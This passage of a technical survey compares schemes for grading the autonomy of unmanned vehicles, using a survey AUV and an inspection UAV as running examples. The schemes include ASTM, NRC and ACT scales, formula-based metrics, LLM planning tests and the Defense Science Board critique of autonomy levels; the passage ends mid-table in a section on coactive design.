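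The follow-up paper, *Metric assessment of autonomous capabilities in unmanned maritime vehicles* (Insaurralde and Lane, 2014), widened the subject to all unmanned maritime vehicles. It statistically compared assessment frameworks from different domains to help devise guidelines for maritime vehicles. According to the abstract, there was still no agreement on what to evaluate. Such a comparison can show which aspects assessors often score, but a commonly scored aspect, such as interaction with an operator, may be a poor guide under water.

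ASTM had published a more concrete scheme in 2006. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Unmanned Undersea Vehicles (UUV) Autonomy and Control* covers vehicles that can work for long periods without outside help. They have to carry out their planned sortie and, unless they are expendable, return to a meeting point for recovery. The guide lists the capabilities such a system needs, with a method of verifying them, and gives a separate level of autonomy for each of three criteria:

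- situational awareness
- decision-making, planning and control
- external interactions

ASTM does not combine the three levels into one index. This suits AUVs, because a vehicle's ability to communicate is different from its ability to operate without communicating. The survey AUV would presumably get a low grade for external interactions, but this would neither lower nor raise its grade for planning.

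The guide also has limits that matter to a buyer. It leaves safety to the system's designer and covers payloads, such as the sonar that does the survey, only briefly. ASTM withdrew the guide in 2015 without a replacement, and the page for ASTM's *Subcommittee F41.01 on Autonomy and Control* lists no active or proposed standards.

### The National Research Council's two dimensions

The National Research Council also reproduces a ten-level scale from the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, with a column for perception and situation awareness. At level 1 the vehicle has only the sensors a remote driver needs. At level 3 it follows a path that people planned, with a basic database of its surroundings. At level 7 it merges data from its own sensors, and from level 8 it also merges data from other vehicles. A lone AUV therefore could not rise above level 7, however well it reasoned.

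The committee concluded that no single number can describe a system's autonomy completely, and proposed describing it with two dimensions. Mission complexity is the number of functions that the people and machines together can perform, such as launching, searching for targets or avoiding weather. The degree of autonomy is the share of these functions that the system performs without people. A thermostat is 100% autonomous but performs a very simple task, while a crewed fighter performs complex missions with little autonomy.

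The committee defines mission autonomy as mission complexity multiplied by the percentage of mission time that doesn't require the operator, on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose low, medium and high complexity count as 1, 2 and 3. The survey AUV gets 1 × 100% = 1. The inspection UAV has a more complex mission, but its operator is busy for 60% of the flight, so it gets 2 × 40% = 0.8. Because complexity is a factor, a simple device such as a thermostat can't reach the top of the scale, even if it needs no operator.

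For AUVs, however, the degree of autonomy is almost useless as a dimension. The committee describes it both as the percentage of time without operator intervention and as the percentage of capabilities that the system handles without real-time human interaction. Every AUV without a communication link gets 100% on either definition. That leaves mission complexity to distinguish between them, but it counts functions regardless of how well the vehicle performs them. An AUV that could diagnose its failed sonar would have one more function than the survey AUV, which is probably not enough to move it from low to medium.

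The committee also placed several military vehicles on the two axes and found that mission complexity and autonomy rose together almost perfectly. It took this as a sign that designers were equating autonomy with the ability to do harder tasks, and so were overlooking other combinations. The eight ground vehicles that engineers graded with ALFUS showed the opposite pattern, with the most independent vehicles tending to have the simplest missions and surroundings. Both sets are small and the positions are estimates, so neither pattern can be generalized. The survey AUV, which is fully independent and has a simple mission, is an example of a combination the committee thought designers were neglecting.

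### A ladder with three parts

In November 2015 the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT), a US group that works on instruments for coastal waters, held a workshop on small surface craft for mapping shallow water. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* includes an autonomy scale by Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire, based on the participants' discussions. The scale is meant for surface and underwater vessels and separately grades a vessel's knowledge of its own condition, its conduct of the mission and its handling of its instruments.

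| Level | Self-awareness | Operations | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote piloting | Sends its position, speed and perhaps battery state to the operator | The operator controls thrust and rudder | The operator sets up and runs the instruments |
| 2. Basic | Logs its own condition and raises alarms at fixed limits | Follows a list of waypoints and lines | Switches instruments on and off where the plan specifies |
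| 3. Intermediate | Uses models, for example to predict whether its fuel will last | Adjusts the plan by fixed rules to hazards known in advance | Changes instrument settings where the plan specifies |
| 4. Advanced | Notices when it does not respond as its model predicts, and switches to a backup | Detects and avoids unknown hazards | Adjusts instrument settings to measured conditions |
| 5. Planning | Creates or substantially changes the mission, considering objectives, power, obstacles and instruments together | Same as self-awareness | Same as self-awareness |

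The survey AUV is at level 3 for self-awareness, because it predicts whether its battery will last, and level 2 for sensors, because it starts and stops its sonar at the ends of the lines. Operations are harder to grade. The AUV follows a list of lines, which is level 2, but choosing the best set of lines for the remaining energy is close to one of the scale's examples of level 5. The AUV also does not meet level 4, because it cannot detect an unknown obstacle.

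The self-awareness and sensor columns also don't cover a broken sonar with no spare. The first covers switching to a backup when one of a redundant pair fails, and the second covers adjusting a working instrument. A broken sonar is clearly relevant only at level 5, where the vessel has to consider the state of its instruments when it plans.

ACT pairs the five levels of autonomy with three levels of supervision. In attended operation, someone watches continuously and is ready to act. In monitored operation, someone checks at regular intervals and can take over by remote control. In independent operation, people review the vessel's status periodically and otherwise rely on its alarms. The operator considers the surroundings and the vessel's autonomy, then chooses enough supervision to keep the risk tolerable.

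One example is a 20-foot survey vessel ten nautical miles offshore in light traffic. It is at level 2 for operations but level 1 for self-awareness and sensors, so it has no alarms and someone has to run the sonar by hand. An organisation would probably choose attended operation. The vessel can follow its lines by itself, but the number of people needed to watch it depends on its two lower grades. The grades can also change at sea. If the obstacle-avoidance system breaks, the mission may continue, but at a lower level of autonomy and with closer supervision.

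If the obstacle sensor on a submerged AUV breaks, its operators cannot supervise it more closely, and without a link they do not get the alarms that independent operation relies on. They can only reduce the risk before launch, by choosing safer water or a more capable vehicle. This makes the self-awareness grade more important for an AUV than for a surface craft. The workshop judged that surface craft at the time needed so much monitoring that "unmanned" was a better word for them than "autonomous".

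*Survey on autonomous surface vessels* (Schiaretti, Chen and Negenborn, 2017) also grades parts of a vessel separately, including how it handles exceptions. How a vehicle handles exceptions is probably the most useful thing to know about it when nobody can reach it, but the grade depends on how the software selects a response to a fault.

### From a failed sonar to a new plan

Many designs store information about the vehicle in an ontology, a collection of concepts, facts and relations that software can reason over. For the survey AUV, the ontology might record that the vehicle has a sonar on each side, that both share a power supply, and that mapping requires at least one working sonar and a known position. Suppose the port sonar stops returning echoes after the eighth line.

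1. **Detection.** The software compares the sonar's output with what a model of the vehicle and seabed predicts. The National Research Council calls this method analytical redundancy and found it in crewed vehicles in 2005, but seldom in autonomous ones.
2. **Diagnosis.** The sonar may have failed, its power supply may have failed, or the AUV may be too far above the seabed. The starboard sonar still works, and the ontology records that it depends on the same power supply and the same height. The fault must therefore be in the port sonar or its cable.
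3. **Capability check.** The software removes the port sonar from the list of working parts and applies its rules again. The AUV can no longer map a full-width strip, but it can still map a half-width one.
4. **New plan.** The battery has enough energy for 12 more lines. Covering the rest of the area at half width would take 24.

The planner must now choose between keeping the AUV on its 12 planned lines, which leaves gaps between the strips, and moving the lines closer together, which maps half of the remaining area without gaps. Ignoring turns, both plans cover as much seabed as 14 of the original lines, or 70% of the survey. A crew clearing a lane through a minefield would want the smaller, complete map, while a geologist might prefer strips spread over the whole area. The software can choose sensibly only if someone has specified the purpose of the survey.

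Planning also takes time, during which an AUV uses battery power. NASA's Remote Agent ran the Deep Space One spacecraft for several days, using models of the hardware to diagnose failures and replan activities. The National Research Council notes that planners of this type can take hours to produce a large plan unless programmers supply shortcuts.

Miguelañez, Patrón and colleagues at Heriot-Watt demonstrated part of this sequence with a framework, published in 2011, for improving the situation awareness of AUVs. One program monitors the vehicle's condition, another plans its mission, and the two share information through an ontology. During a mission, the team simulated a hardware fault in a REMUS 100, the type of AUV in Thieme and Utne's risk model. The monitoring program reported the fault and the planner adapted the mission. Because the ontology gave them a common vocabulary, neither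 program had to depend on the details of that vehicle.

Engineers can instead work through the faults before launch. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) sets out a method in which people list a mission's objectives, identify the capabilities and systems each one needs, and trace how each system failure would affect the mission. They then reduce the most serious risks and repeat the analysis. The method uses the same relations as the ontology, but engineers do the reasoning ashore, where they have time to find mistakes.

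Designers who prepare a response to each possible failure have to cover many cases. An AUV with ten parts has ten possible single failures and 45 possible pairs, so covering both would take 55 responses. Software that reasons over an ontology can derive the consequences of any of these failures from one set of facts, but its conclusions may be wrong if those facts are inaccurate or incomplete. For example, if nobody recorded that two sonars share a power supply, the software might diagnose two broken sonars when a single fuse has blown.

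### Adding language models to the ontology

Ontologies have trouble with knowledge that nobody has written down. Large language models handle loosely worded requests better, but they can invent facts. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran et al., 2026) combines the two so that each might make up for the other's weakness.

The ontology contains the vehicle's components, the capabilities each type of mission needs, and the available actions, with the conditions that must hold before and after each action. Rules derive capabilities from components. For example, a vehicle can plan paths if it can determine its own position and has a path-planning algorithm. Separate language models then identify the type of mission in an operator's request, judge whether the vehicle can do it, write a plan, and carry out the plan by calling tested robot functions. Another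 model is meant to diagnose faults using the ontology and web searches, but the team has not yet reported tests of it.

The tests ran three models, Llama3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, on a laptop connected to a simulator. Running the models locally matters for an AUV, which could not reach a data centre from the seabed. However, the simulated vehicle was remotely operated, and the operator could revise the plan and approve or correct each action.

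To test the feasibility judgement, the team asked for an inspection that would produce a 3D map and identify anodes for testing. Anodes are blocks of metal that corrode in place of the structure they protect, and testing them requires a mechanical arm. One version of the vehicle could do both the inspection and the testing, one had no arm and could do only the inspection, and one could do neither. Each model judged each version five times with the ontology's list of mission requirements and five times without it.

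| Model and information | Fully capable vehicle | Partly capable vehicle | Incapable vehicle | Correct out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 with requirements | 60% | 80% | 100% | 12 |
| Llama3 without | 100% | 40% | 100% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 with requirements | 20% | 20% | 100% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 without | 60% | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| GPT-OSS with requirements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| GPT-OSS without | 100% | 40% | 100% | 12 |

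GPT-OSS judged the partly capable vehicle correctly in all five runs with the list of requirements and in two of five without it. Without the list, the models tended to declare the whole mission possible, although the vehicle had no arm. When they did recognise that only part of the mission was possible, they named the wrong missing component. Ellis and colleagues conclude that these results validate using an ontology.

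The totals in the last column, calculated from the reported percentages, are less favourable. With the ontology's list, GPT-OSS's total rose, Llama3's stayed the same and Qwen2.5's fell by one, because the two weaker models did worse on the fully capable vehicle. With only five runs, a gap as wide as GPT-OSS's, five correct against two, would turn up in about one experiment in six even if the list made no difference.

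It is also odd to use a language model to judge feasibility. The rules already determine what the vehicle can do and the ontology lists what the mission needs, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare the two without error. The language model is more useful one step earlier, in identifying what kind of mission the operator is asking for. Qwen2.5 was the worst at judging feasibility but the best at identifying the mission, with 100% correct against 87% for the other two models.

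### What the plans imply for a grade

The planning test is closer to what an AUV needs when something goes wrong. Each model wrote five plans for the mission above and five for a simpler one that required only a 3D map.

| Model | Mission | Each step's conditions met | Plan would complete the mission | No redundant or contradictory steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | Map and anode test | 20% | 0% | 0% |
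| Llama3 | Map only | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Map and anode test | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 | Map only | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | Map and anode test | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS | Map only | 100% | 100% | 60% |

All three models look like competent planners on the simple mission, but when the anode test is added, the best produces only two workable plans out of five and the others produce none. A planning grade therefore means little unless it is reported with the mission used to assess the vehicle. All three models would also meet a criterion such as "plans its own mission" because they all produced plans, so a scale based only on whether a function exists would not distinguish between them.

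The last column shows the risk of judging plans by their appearance. Four of GPT-OSS's five anode plans had no redundant or contradictory steps, yet only two of the five would have completed the mission. An operator could easily approve a tidy plan that fails.

A vehicle's overall reliability also depends on every function in the chain. If Qwen2.5 identified the mission and GPT-OSS judged its feasibility and wrote the plan, the success rates for these three steps on the harder mission would be 100%, 100% and 40%, so about 40% of requests would lead to a workable plan.

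In the easier execution test, the models carried out one four-step plan to map a simulated wind turbine, in a scenario without faults. GPT-OSS called the four correct actions and needed no human correction. Qwen2.5 averaged 7.4 actions, 2.4 of them wrong, and needed 3.4 corrections. Llama3 did so badly that the team left out its results. The number of corrections is a useful measure here because an operator was watching. On a submerged AUV, those mistakes would go uncorrected.

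Ellis and colleagues plan to test the system in the real world and to develop the diagnosis further. This kind of software can be tested on real marine robots. Insaurralde's *Intelligent Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles* describes a control architecture that lets a surface craft and an underwater vehicle cooperate on underwater tasks. He tested it in simulation and then in trials.

*SUAVE* (2023), a simulated testbed for self-adapting AUVs, offers a way to measure the value of reasoning. The AUV has to find a pipeline and then inspect it within a time limit while conditions change. The testbed records the search time and the metres of pipeline inspected. It runs the same mission with software that reasons about which configuration to use, with software that picks configurations at random, and with a fixed configuration. Because no two simulated runs are exactly alike, the testbed automates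 repeated runs.

Testers can compare the reasoning software with both a fixed configuration and a version that makes random changes. If the software beats only the fixed configuration, the benefit may come from making any change at all. If it also beats the random version, it is probably choosing its changes well. For the survey AUV, testers could disable one sonar at a random moment and compare the area mapped using the reasoning planner, a planner that drops survey lines at random, and the original plan.

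## Measures that reduce autonomy to one number

A single number would be convenient for a buyer comparing two vehicles, though the ALFUS working group thought one too simple to describe a vehicle. Scales made of written levels also leave many cases unclear. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, by Gyagenda and Roth, recounts a test in which Clothier, Williams and Perez applied ten frameworks to six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that one did not separate unsupervised, supervised and remotely operated aircraft. A formula could be more precise if people can measure its inputs.

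### Goals multiplied by uncertainty

Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, argues that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties, such as wind, currents or worn parts. It must achieve all the goals in the presence of all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. If there were no uncertainties, engineers could program every action in advance. The level of autonomy, L, is:

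L = M_G × M_U

M_G measures the goals by their number, complexity and importance. M_U measures the uncertainties by their number, size and frequency.

If two AUVs map the same area and one copes with stronger currents, that one has the higher L, but this ranking is clear without a formula. If one AUV copes with stronger currents and the other can also identify objects, the ranking depends on how a knot of current is weighted against identifying an object. Antsaklis gives no method for deciding that, but acknowledges that comparisons become more complex when the goals differ.

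One vehicle can also have several values of L, because it can pursue easy goals under more uncertainty than hard ones. Antsaklis proposes finding the largest product over all possible sets of goals. Suppose the survey AUV's battery holds enough energy for 22 lines. Let M_G be the number of lines its owners require, and M_U the energy it can lose to currents and still succeed, measured in lines. Requiring all 20 lines gives 20 × 2 = 40, and requiring 14 gives 14 × 8 = 112. The product is largest when the owners require 11 of the 20 lines, which gives 11 × 11 = 121.

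Antsaklis also gives the version L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures the outside intervention the system needs to achieve its goals. The two versions agree only if M_U × M_I = 1. The paper applies both to the SAE levels for cars. It sets M_G at 10 throughout, on the assumption that the goal is always to drive as well as a person, and assigns the other values by hand.

| SAE level | M_U | L = M_G × M_U | M_I | L = M_G / M_I |
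|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A Level 5 car is 1.25 times as autonomous as a Level 4 car by the first version and 20 times as autonomous by the second. The results differ because M_U × M_I at Level 4 is 1 in the first version and 16 in the second, though both sets of inputs look reasonable. The inputs also come from the SAE levels rather than from any particular car. A Level 4 shuttle confined to one street would therefore get 80 and a Level 2 motorway car 40, although the motorway car probably copes with far more uncertainty.

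### Counting interventions

Assessors can count interventions more easily than they can measure uncertainty. Meakin (2021), in *Quantifying Turing*, refines the ALFUS model with three metrics intended for any system, including a human being. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, reproduces Meakin's formula for the Behavioural Independence Level (BIL), which corresponds to human independence in ALFUS. Tidied up, it is:

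BIL = 10 × (N_env − N_sup) / N_env

N_env is the number of times the environment's state changes, and N_sup is the number of interactions with a supervisor. If the inspection UAV meets 40 changes, such as gusts and turning blades, and its operator intervenes six times, its BIL is 10 × 34/40 = 8.5.

ALFUS's time ratio put the same UAV between levels 4 and 6, because its operator was busy for 60% of the flight. The BIL is higher because it leaves out how long each intervention lasts, so a two-second approval counts as much as five minutes of manual flying. The BIL also depends on which changes the assessor records, and is 5.0 with only 12 major changes but 9.85 with 400 small gusts.

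The survey AUV scores 10 on every dive, even if it ignores every change, because the formula as Pittman reproduces it has no term for how well the vehicle responds. The AUV similarly got a perfect ALFUS time ratio with a broken sonar. Meakin's other metrics may catch a failed mission, because the model is meant to compare performance on comparable sets of missions. Antsaklis's definition avoids the problem by counting the intervention a system needs, including help the AUV with the broken sonar needed but did not get.

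A simple fix would be to count only the changes that the vehicle handled acceptably without a supervisor. If the AUV met five changes that mattered and handled only its low battery acceptably, it would score 10 × 1/5 = 2. The assessor would then have to decide which responses were acceptable, which requires knowledge of the mission.

Meakin also distinguishes executive autonomy (independence while carrying out a mission) from developmental autonomy (independence while preparing for it). This distinction helps with the question of whether human planning before launch should count. The survey AUV has high executive autonomy but low developmental autonomy, because people draw its survey lines.

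An older formula, from a 2005 paper on underwater vehicles by Curtin and colleagues, measures communication instead. As Gyagenda and Roth give it, autonomy is:

α = C × (B_C / B_T)^−i × (T_C / T_T)^−j

B_C is the number of control bits, B_T the total message size, T_C the contact time and T_T the mission time, while C, i and j are constants. If j is 1, halving the contact time doubles the score. With no contact, the formula divides by zero and the score becomes infinite. Adding an acoustic modem that reported the AUV's position every few minutes would help its crew find it, but would lower its score from infinite to finite.

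### Adding up separate abilities

Hrabia and colleagues (2015), whom Pittman credits with laying the groundwork for modern quantification, score several abilities and add the results. The abilities are perceiving, acting, reasoning about the surroundings, learning, planning and deciding. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure each ability to get a raw value, C. For sensors, C is the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the sensors that belong to each type. Four sensors of different types give 1.39, and four identical cameras give 0. For planning, C is the share of the possible tasks serving a goal that the software can work out for itself.
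2. Normalise it as (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min). C_min and C_max are the lowest and highest values among the systems compared, unless the assessor sets wider limits.
3. Multiply by w × R × (1 − I). The weights w add up to 1. R is the reliability of any outside system to which the vehicle delegates the ability, and I is the extent to which outsiders restrict it.
4. Add the results to get a score between 0 and 1.

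The third step lowers the score in the same way for unreliable help and for human checks. A robot that sends its pictures to a recognition service with 80% accuracy loses a fifth of its score for that ability, and so does a robot whose recognitions a person has to confirm 20% of the time. Delegating to a perfectly reliable service doesn't lower the score, as long as the robot can take the job back. By contrast, an aircraft that relies on GPS gets a lower rating on Kendoul's scale, however reliable GPS is.

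The second step causes more trouble. A team might compare the two example vehicles on sensor diversity and on how often each updates its picture of its surroundings, giving the two measures equal weight.

| Vehicle | Diversity | Updates a second | Score, two vehicles | Score, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey AUV | 1.39 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspection UAV | 0.69 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Racing drone | 0.69 | 110 | – | 0.5 |

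The AUV and the UAV tie when the team compares only those two, because each is best on one measure and worst on the other. They would still tie if the UAV made only 11 updates a second. Adding a racing drone to the comparison cuts the UAV's score to a fifth of the AUV's, although neither vehicle has changed. Fixing the limits in advance solves this, but people then have to agree on them. The framework also deliberately leaves out performance, so an inaccurate sonar that is good enough for the job adds as much diversity as an accurate one.

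Hrabia and colleagues recommend comparing systems only within a stated context. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) instead presents a measure that does not depend on context. It develops the component testing proposed in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* and calls the resulting number the non-contextual autonomous potential. Component tests cost less than field trials, and the result still applies when the mission changes. But components that work well separately can still fail together. A sonar might detect a mooring chain in a tank and a planner might steer round chains in simulation, yet at sea the detection might reach the planner too late for the AUV to turn. If Antsaklis is right that autonomy exists only with respect to goals and uncertainties, the number can at most measure potential.

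### Performance against a stated requirement

Gyagenda and Roth list the capabilities a vehicle needs for a given task and set a required precision and response time for each. Their method grades only fully autonomous operation and puts every vehicle with external control or supervision at level 0.

For each capability, the reliability C_rel is σ_ref² / σ_act², the error variance that the requirement allows divided by the variance that testers measure. The responsiveness C_res is t_ref / t_act, the required response time divided by the actual one. Each ratio is set to 0 if the vehicle misses the requirement.

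Levels 1 to 4 record where the vehicle meets its requirements. A level 4 vehicle meets them in every region where it has to work. A vehicle at level 3, 2 or 1 meets them only in some regions, because of its response times, its precision or both. A separate "degree of autonomy" (DoA) records how far the vehicle exceeds the requirements:

DoA = 1 / Σ [1 / (C_rel × C_res²)]

The sum runs over all the required capabilities. In the case study, two hypothetical cars drive in a world with only motorways and built-up areas, where driving requires seven capabilities.

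| Car | Level | DoA, motorways | DoA, built-up areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.795 | Misses the requirements |
| B | 4 | 0.576 | 0.461 |

Car A can tell its position along the road only to within a metre. That is enough on the motorway, where the limit is 1.4 metres, but not in town, where it is 0.29 metres. Car B works everywhere and controls its position much more precisely, but it has the lower DoA on motorways because it only just meets the requirement for sideways speed. That capability makes up about half of the sum in the formula. If car B matched car A on sideways speed, its DoA would rise from 0.576 to 0.776.

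The DoA therefore penalises a vehicle heavily for its weakest capability. However, its scores cannot be compared between tasks, because a vehicle that exactly meets seven requirements scores 1/7, or 0.14, while one that exactly meets four scores 0.25.

Gyagenda and Roth argue that earlier metrics are easy to game. They mainly criticize the disengagement rate, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses for self-driving cars. This rate records how often the automated driving hands over control or stops. A company can improve its rate by testing on easy routes, at quiet times of day or in good weather. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

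Their own measure is less vulnerable to this because each region has its own requirement, so an easy motorway run does not help a car qualify for town. But they let manufacturers set the requirements, and a manufacturer can quadruple its reliability score by doubling the permitted error. The protection therefore depends on a regulator setting the requirements. Even an organiser with an interest in precise rules may leave requirements open. Gyagenda and Roth found that the rules of a US defence research agency's contest for robots that search underground left most of the requirements to the teams.

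The method also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that functions are always available. Gyagenda and Roth concede that this may be impractical in some applications. The availability assumption fails, for example, when a sonar stops working after eight lines.

The inspection UAV is at level 0 because it has an operator. The survey AUV gets no level because it has neither collision avoidance nor communication under water, and both are on the list of capabilities for mapping and survey work. It would be reasonable to drop communication from the list for an AUV, but not collision avoidance. The same AUV scores 10 out of 10 on Meakin's BIL.

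### Inferring a level by watching

All these measures require information from inside the project, such as the vehicle's goals or its operator's log. Pittman wanted a measure for someone who meets an unknown vehicle in the field, such as a soldier who needs to know whether a drone has a pilot.

The observer records the vehicle's actions in order and compares them with a table of the actions a person would take. The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. If a human pilot would approach, climb, photograph, move, photograph and return, and the drone does the same but takes one extra photograph, the edit distance is 1. Pittman takes a larger distance to mean more autonomy and converts the score to a minimum SAE level. Scores below 2 mean Level 1, scores from 2 to 2.9 mean Level 2, and so on up to Level 5.

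The main weakness is the assumption that autonomous vehicles behave unlike people. A beginner flying by remote control may behave very unlike the pilot in the table and so get a high level, while software trained to imitate good pilots would get a low one. The formula also doesn't correct for flight length, and an hour of flying leaves room for more differences than a minute. Finally, the algorithm ignores actions that are missing from the human table, although an action no person could perform would be the best evidence that software was in control.

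Pittman presents the idea as a theoretical framework and reports no experiment. A test would need vehicles whose level of autonomy is already known. Several pilots, good and bad, would fly a mission by hand, and software would fly the same mission at several levels of supervision. Observers who did not know how each vehicle was controlled would record the flights with the same instrument used to produce the human table, as Pittman's method requires. The measure would pass if its scores rose with the true level. If beginners scored as high as the software, the measure would be detecting unusual flying rather than autonomy.

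### What each measure needs

| Measure | Inputs | Could an outsider compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Antsaklis | Values for goals and uncertainties | Only after choosing the values |
| Meakin (BIL) | Counts of changes and interactions | With the operator's log |
| Hrabia and colleagues | Details of sensors, software and outside help, plus weights | Hardly, without the design |
| Durst and colleagues | Tests of each component | With the vehicle and a laboratory |
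| Gyagenda and Roth | Requirements, measured errors and response times | With the vehicle and a test site |
| Pittman | Observed actions and a table of human actions | Yes, if the method works |

Gyagenda and Roth's inputs are the most useful to a buyer or regulator, who can demand a test, because each input is a physical quantity that two laboratories could measure separately and compare. A BIL is easier to obtain, but it means little unless the buyer also knows which changes the assessor counted and how the vehicle responded to them.

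Someone who only sees the vehicle go past can measure its autonomy only with a method like Pittman's. Even this is difficult under water, because an observer would need sonar to follow the AUV through its dive. Most evidence about a dive comes from the AUV's own log, which omits any change the AUV did not detect.

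## The case against levels and what is proposed instead

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force that advised the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy and offered a different framework for designing unmanned systems. The task force rejected the assumption behind every scale and formula described so far, that people can usefully grade a vehicle's autonomy.

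### The Defense Science Board's objections

The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels. It mainly objected that levels focus on the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and its operator work together. Developers had turned the levels into roadmaps, with a list of functions to build for each step.

The inspection UAV's operator approves each new route, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A team aiming for a higher level would remove the approval, even though showing the operator the obstacle more clearly might prevent more collisions without changing the level.

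The task force also objected that levels imply discrete grades of intelligence. It blamed a misreading of Sheridan's list, which provided terms for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Developers had read it as a scale of increasing difficulty, with each vehicle at one level. But a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once, and the levels can change during the mission.

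This last point is a strong argument against giving a whole vehicle one number, but a weak one against grading each function separately, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed in 2000. The complaint about discrete grades is less convincing, because the task force itself describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision, and levels are one way of dividing a continuum.

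The most serious criticism of levels is that they put the computer at the centre. According to the task force, this focus led to "brittle" designs, which work in expected conditions but fail outside them, so the services needed extra people to fill the gaps. But the task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not. It also found that the services had rushed unmanned systems into war without enough training or time to work out how to use them, which could explain many of the same problems.

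### Three views of a design

Under the task force's framework, designers examine a system from three views.

1. **Cognitive echelon.** Designers list the decisions that people make at each rank. A vehicle or sensor operator controls movement, sensors and communications. A team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. For each function, the designers decide whether a person, a computer or both should perform it.
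2. **Mission dynamics.** Designers repeat this for the start, middle and end of the mission, and for surprises such as new targets or bad weather. The task force found that most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle part.
3. **System trade-offs.** Designers check what the new automation could make worse elsewhere in the system.

The third view covers five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What has to be balanced | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
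|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in others | More precise results in well-understood situations | Brittleness |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing power | A wrong plan that is hard to revise |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Decisions made at a suitable rank | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A suitable balance of area and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
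| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, and risks matched to priorities | Breakdown of cooperation |

The survey AUV that keeps running its lines after its sonar fails has a poor balance under "plans" because it follows its plan efficiently but never checks whether the plan still makes sense.

The task force illustrated other trade-offs with the Predator, a large US military UAV. Under "perspectives", it reported that the extra data from Predators required 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Under "responsibility", it estimated that automatic takeoff and landing could cut Predator operating costs by 30%. Under "fitness", it reported that commanders' demand for UAVs grew from an expected 20 round-the-clock patrols to 85. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol, and at that rate 85 patrols would need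 14,450 people.

The echelon view includes the analysts, but none of the aircraft scales discussed earlier would, because analysts work far from the aircraft and never control it. However, the Predator figures do not show that levels caused the problem. The analysts were needed because the aircraft collected more data, and the number of patrols grew because commanders wanted more. The take-off and landing example even suits a scale that grades each function, since the remedy is to automate two functions further.

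The framework is also unfinished. The task force called it a candidate and a point of departure, and said that balancing "fitness" would require a formal measure of brittleness. Without one, designers have to judge for themselves whether a design is resilient enough.

### Seven myths

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their 2013 article in response to the task force. They argue that designers hold seven mistaken beliefs about autonomous systems:

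1. Autonomy is a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. Machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

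They answer the first belief by distinguishing self-sufficiency from self-directedness. They answer the fourth by pointing out that every machine has limits. Software may perform superbly in the conditions its designers anticipated and fail badly just outside them.

The sixth belief matters most to people who buy unmanned vehicles to reduce staffing. When a machine takes over a task, the person's job changes to setting goals, monitoring and correcting. This can require new skills, and the extra work often comes at the wrong time. Savings can also disappear because organisations use better technology to do more. Bradshaw and colleagues call this the law of stretched systems, and the growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits it well. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, also reject the beliefs that automation reduces the need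 for staff and operator training and leads to fewer errors.

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections to levels. One of the strongest is that levels are not consistently ordered, because it is not always clear which of two actions is higher. They also object that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. Grading each stage of the work separately partly answers this objection. Their complaint that levels give software designers too little guidance is fair, but it applies almost as well to the task force's framework.

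The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups were probably drawing on the same ideas. Robert Hoffman and David Woods, who helped write the myths article, had published a paper on five fundamental trade-offs in 2011, and the task force cited other work by Woods.

### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, another contributor to the myths article, works on an alternative called coactive design, which centers on interdependence, or how a person and a machine rely on each other during a task. Designers who use it decide who performs the task, as they would with a scale of human control, but they also work out how the other party could help and what each needs to know about the other.

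Bradshaw and colleagues explain that members of a team have to observe, understand and predict one another. They contrast this with "strong silent" automation, which does a lot without showing what it is doing or why. A machine also has to respond to directions when something goes wrong.

Applied to the inspection UAV, the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Who performs it | How the other party can help | What the design needs |
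|---|---|---|---|
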